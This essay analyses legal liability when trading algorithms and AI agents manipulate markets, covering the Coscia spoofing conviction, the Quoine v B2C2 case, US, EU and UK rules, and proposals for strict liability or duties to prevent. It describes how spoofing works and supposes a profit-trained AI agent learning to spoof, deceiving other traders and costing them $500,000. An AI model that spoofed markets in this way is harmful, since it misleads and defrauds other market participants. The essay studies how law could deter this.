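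In 2015, a US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud. He had commissioned two programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. To sell five copper contracts, a program placed a small sell order just above the market price and then much larger buy orders just below it. The apparent demand pushed the price up, the small order traded, and the program cancelled the large ones. It then did the reverse to buy five contracts back one price step lower. A full round took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia made $1.4 million from tens of thousands of rounds. The court sentenced him to three years in prison.

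US law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors therefore had to show that Coscia already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) upheld the conviction and found strong evidence of intent in how the programs worked. They cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when the small order had traded, or when part of a large order traded. The last condition is the most revealing, because a trader who wanted to buy would want a large bid to trade, but Coscia's programs withdrew the rest. The programmer also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy.

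The trading record supported this evidence. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, while 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders did.

An agent that learned the same pattern from a reward for profit, as Byrd's did in simulation, could have just as lopsided a record. Investigators could run the agent to find out what makes it cancel, and might discover that it withdraws every large bid that begins to trade. But that would show only what the agent does. Coscia's cancellation rules were evidence of his intent because he had commissioned them, whereas the agent's would have come from training. The law against spoofing also applies to a "person".

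A language-model agent's mandate can still be evidence of what a person intended, as Coscia's request to his programmer was. "Bid high, then cancel once the price moves" would be damning, while "make as much as you can" would prove little. The model might also write out a plan to mislead other traders, but it would be hard to call that the user's plan unless the user had read it and let the agent carry on.

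Knowledge gained later also matters. If a trader discovers on Monday that an agent always cancels its large bids, and the trader leaves it running, Tuesday's orders look much more like Coscia's. The intent rule is therefore weakest before anyone examines the agent's behaviour, which gives a firm a reason to avoid examining it.

### What the programmer knew

The Singapore case concerned Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange. On 19 April 2017, a program that supplied orders to the exchange lost access to outside prices, and the order book thinned out. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, by sending market orders to buy the cryptocurrency ether. These orders matched sell orders from B2C2, a market maker whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, far above the market rate, when the book was nearly empty.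 Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. But nobody on either side had known that these trades would take place. A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because both programs were deterministic. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and generally does only what its programmer wrote.

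The court asked whether B2C2's programmer had known that nobody would accept the fallback price except by mistake, and had set out to exploit that. It found that he had included the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. It also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, rather than about a term of the contract, and it therefore let the trades stand.

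Suppose a market maker's agent learned to quote 10 bitcoin because a few absurd trades in its training data had been very profitable. The programmer never entered that number and may never have thought about empty order books. Under the court's test, the programmer probably knew nothing relevant, so the trades would stand even though the agent had learned to profit from other people's errors. If the programmer had written the same rule in order to profit from those errors, the market maker could lose the case.

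Determinism is also a poor test of whether a programmer chose what a program does. A trained neural network that always picks the move with the highest estimated value gives the same output for the same input, but no programmer chose those outputs. A hand-written program that varies the timing of its orders at random is not deterministic, although its author knows how it behaves. The legal article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes deterministic algorithms both as giving repeatable outputs and as applying pre-programmed rules. The trained network fits only the first description. It would be more useful to ask whether a person chose the behaviour or could have foreseen it.

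Under the Singapore judgment, programmers can be treated as knowing of a mistake if they foresaw the type of mistake, even if they didn't foresee the exact one. Their knowledge counts up to the moment the contract is made, so someone who learns of a problem and keeps the program running to exploit it can't plead ignorance. Deliberately ignoring the obvious also counts as knowledge. A separate rule, based on fairness, can cover a party who should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

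A firm that had read about learned spoofing and never checked for it might be in difficulty under some of these rules. But the rules determine only whether a contract stands, and knowing that an agent might misbehave is very different from knowing that only a mistaken person would accept its price. The Singapore Court of Appeal thought that existing law was adequate for the case before it, and that any more fundamental change might be better left to legislators.

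### When recklessness is not enough

The section of US law under which prosecutors charged Coscia with spoofing also bans two other practices, and each requires a different state of mind. The table sets out the differences, following *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

| Practice | State of mind required |
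|---|---|
| Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest available bid | None |
| Disrupting orderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange works out the settlement price | Recklessness or intent |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel; recklessness is not enough |

The CFTC uses "recklessness" to mean conduct so careless that it is very hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Suppose a firm releases a profit-seeking agent without checking it for spoofing, and the agent misleads other traders with large bids. If this happens at midday, the firm has probably not broken the spoofing rule, however reckless it was, but if the bids disrupt the closing period, it may have broken the law, because the closing-period rule covers recklessness. The CFTC notes that bids can disrupt the closing period by sending false signals, even if nobody trades against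 them.

The gap is narrower than this comparison suggests. A 2011 CFTC rule against manipulative and deceptive devices covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, so the CFTC might use it against spoofing that an agent had learned. The CFTC would still have to prove recklessness, and a firm that tested sensibly but missed the problem would have a good defence. Congress also allowed the CFTC to prohibit by regulation any other practice that is "disruptive of fair and equitable trading", so it could close much of the gap without a new law.

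Coscia's appeal illustrates a good reason for requiring intent. He argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing measurable separated him from the rest. Judge Ripple replied that Coscia's intent set him apart. An honest trader places an order hoping it will trade and cancels if conditions change, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. If lawmakers dropped the intent requirement, they would need another way to protect honest market makers.

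### Judging the signal instead

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies much less on intent. An order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The trader has a defence if the order had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that a regulator has accepted. The regulation also counts algorithmic strategies that create false signals by placing and cancelling orders as manipulation. An EU regulator could therefore fine a firm for spoofing that its agent had learned, without proving that anyone intended it.

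EU criminal law is closer to the American position. A companion directive requires EU countries to make serious market manipulation a crime when it is intentional. If an EU firm's trading agent learned to spoof, the firm could be fined and lose the profits, but sending someone to prison would normally still require proof of that person's intent.

Judging orders by their signals is difficult because an honest large bid also affects what other traders believe, and the bidder may later cancel it for good reasons. The kind of evidence used against Coscia can help, without reference to his state of mind. If an agent's large bids almost never trade while its small sales on the other side often do, those bids are a poor guide to real demand. Rerunning the agent in a simulator where large bids don't mislead other traders could add to that evidence.

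### Three parties and one spoof

Suppose a developer sells a learning program to 40 small trading firms. One firm sets profit as the reward, trains the program in the developer's simulator, and connects it to a futures exchange through a broker. The agent learns to place large bids, sell a few contracts as the price rises, and then cancel the bids. In its first month it earns $60,000 and costs other traders $500,000. Nobody at the developer, the firm or the broker intended this or noticed it.

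Financial regulators mostly hold the firm that uses the agent responsible. The AFM and ESMA take this view, and RTS 6 makes an EU firm responsible for testing even when it bought the software. In the United States, SEC chairman Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". The law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) reports that, in the view of both the SEC and FINRA, brokers and advisers still have the same duties when they use generative AI to advise retail investors.

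There are good reasons to hold the trading firm responsible for what its agent does. The firm chose to release the agent, keeps its profits and can switch it off. A supervisor knows where to find the firm and doesn't have to work out how three companies built the program. If the developer was at fault, the firm can try to recover the money under their contract. A firm that could blame its supplier would have less reason to test what it bought.

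However, US spoofing law requires intent, so the firm in the example might accept full responsibility for every order its agent places and still not have committed the offence. It might also be too small to pay $500,000, in which case the other traders would bear most of the loss.

A second view is that liability should fall on those who had control. The developer built a simulator in which other traders were easy to fool. The trading firm chose the reward and let the agent cancel orders, and the broker could see the orders and block them. Sharing liability among them would give each a reason to prevent the next case. The developer's share matters most because the developer can correct the program for all 40 clients, while the trading firm can correct only its own copy.

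The shares are hard to decide. A court might assign 50% to the developer, 40% to the firm and 10% to the broker, but it would struggle to justify those figures over 40%, 50% and 10%. The three companies would spend money arguing about them while the traders who lost money waited. Courts could avoid some of this by letting those traders claim the full amount from any of the three companies, which would then settle the shares among themselves.

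### Liability without fault

The legal scholar Alessio Azzutti, his co-authors and others argue that tests such as intent and causation can fail when nobody can explain how a trading algorithm reached its decisions. One alternative is strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its agent causes even if the firm was careful.

The best argument for strict liability is that it encourages firms to test agents before release. Suppose that without a special test, an agent has a 20% chance of learning to spoof and causing $500,000 of harm. The test costs $30,000 and reduces the chance to 2%, which lowers the expected harm from $100,000 to $10,000. The test is well worth doing, but whether the firm runs it depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

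| Rule | Firm's expected cost without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for intended spoofing | $0 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability, every spoof detected | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability, one spoof in ten detected | $10,000 | $31,000 |

Under the intent rule, the test only costs the firm money. Strict liability with perfect detection gives the firm a good reason to run it, even if no regulator has thought of requiring it. This incentive is valuable because the firm usually knows more about its agent than a regulator does.

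As the last row shows, skipping the test is cheaper again if only one spoof in ten is detected. Lawmakers could restore the incentive to test by making the firm pay ten times the harm, but then a careful firm would owe $5 million for an accident it failed to prevent. Calculating the harm would also require working out what prices would have been without the agent. Strict liability also still needs a definition of spoofing that does not depend on intent. If the definition is too broad, honest market makers will trade less or widen their spreads.

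A duty to prevent avoids some of these problems. The firm breaks the law if it fails to take reasonable precautions, whether or not anyone intended harm. In the example, liability would depend on whether the firm had tested the agent against traders who can be fooled and watched for lopsided cancellations. A supervisor can check this before any harm occurs. If it inspects half of all firms, a fine of more than $60,000 for skipping the $30,000 test makes running the test cheaper on average.

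Regulators already penalise firms for poor trading controls without having to show that anyone wanted the disruption, as the SEC did with Knight Capital and the UK authorities did with Citigroup. The same approach suits agents that learn to spoof. But a firm that takes every reasonable precaution and still releases a spoofing agent would owe nothing, and a fine paid to the government doesn't compensate other traders. A firm can also pass a fixed list of tests even if its agent manipulates the market in an unfamiliar way that the tests miss.

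It would be reasonable to fine firms that fail to take precautions and to make every firm, at fault or not, hand back profits from spoofing. The firm in the example would then lose the $60,000 either way, so it would have no financial reason to remain ignorant. A careful firm would not face a ruinous bill for an accident. The other traders would still be left with losses of at least $440,000, which is the strongest argument for making the developer and broker contribute too.

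### Whether existing duties are enough

In Britain, the FCA's Mills Review favours building on current law rather than rushing to write new rules, Chmiel reports. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the review and published it on 6 July 2026, after receiving 140 written submissions and surveying more than 5,000 consumers. The review relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, and on the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business. It also proposes that the FCA use AI in its own supervision.

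The Senior Managers Regime suits learned behaviour quite well. If a British firm released the spoofing agent and broke the rules, the FCA could ask whether the responsible executive had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to prove that the executive wanted the agent to spoof. The Consumer Duty is less relevant to that case, because the people who lost money were other traders, not the firm's retail customers. It matters much more when a broker's own agent harms a customer.

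Neither set of duties covers everyone involved. According to Chmiel, the Mills Review found that 26% of consumers trust general chatbots such as ChatGPT with financial advice. About nine million adults in the UK ask AI apps financial questions, and only about 40% know what protection applies. If a customer followed such advice and placed the trade through a regulated broker, the broker would have duties to the customer, but the company whose chatbot suggested the trade might have none under financial regulation. The review acknowledges that accountability becomes harder to trace as systems act on their own.

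Atkins argues for patience in regulating AI in the United States. In the late 1990s, new electronic trading systems did not fit the rules for exchanges. The SEC's staff spent several years issuing letters that let individual systems operate before the agency wrote a regulation that allowed them to register as brokers. Atkins argues that rules based on today's AI would become outdated, just as earlier rules tied to a particular technology did. He also acknowledges that opaque models make it harder to understand how decisions are made and who makes them.

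That history is a fair argument against telling firms which models to use. It is a weaker argument against liability rules, because a rule about who pays for an agent's misconduct doesn't have to mention any particular technology. Customers are already using these products, and if the SEC waits several years, they will have to find out what protection they have through disputes.

### The unanswered letter

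The letter that Foster and Sherman sent to the SEC on 23 June 2026 tried to get some of those answers sooner. The copy published by Foster carries seven names, while the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) also lists an eighth House Democrat. Among their 13 questions, Foster and Sherman asked:

- what liability AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors;
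- whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent;
- when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser;
- whether agents, or whoever controls them, must act in the user's best interest;
- whether the SEC has enough legal power or needs Congress to act.

The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to a proposal it made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025, which addressed conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' predictive software.

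The letter's signatories asked for a reply by 31 July. A post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), found no public response by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. The SEC may still have responded, since the post points out that agencies often reply to members of Congress without publishing the reply. It also notes that such a letter is only a request and that its signatories belong to the minority party.

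The blog's main criticism is that Atkins's principle works only when it is clear who deployed the agent. Robinhood's in-app agents are a fairly easy case, because Robinhood selects the models. With an outside agent, the broker, the model's developer and the customer could each say that someone else deployed it. Robinhood's terms place the risk on the customer, but that contract can't determine what the broker owes to other traders or to the SEC.

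The SEC could answer much of this without writing a new rule, by stating which duties a broker keeps when a customer connects an outside agent. It could say, for example, that the broker must still watch for manipulation in every account but doesn't have to judge whether the customer's agent gives good advice. These duties would match what the broker can see and control.

### Knowing the agent

The CFTC may act first. In May 2026, its chair, Michael Selig, said the agency might introduce rules on how exchanges and other regulated companies use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). In October, he raised questions about registration and about "know-your-agent" checks.

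The CFTC requires registered firms to supervise their trading diligently, but a company that trades only its own money may not have to register. The small firm in the spoofing example could fall outside that duty, as could a developer that never places an order itself. Requiring both to register would close the gap but would be expensive for small firms, and a developer of a general-purpose language model could reasonably object that trading is only one of the model's thousands of uses.

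The phrase "know your agent" echoes the "know your customer" checks that financial firms carry out on new clients. Checks on agents might record which model and version an account uses, who wrote its instructions and who can switch it off. These records would help investigators find the people they need to question, though they would not decide who is liable. They could also reveal a shared fault. If several of the developer's 40 clients used the same broker, that broker could see that the accounts with the same odd pattern of cancelled bids were all running the same program.
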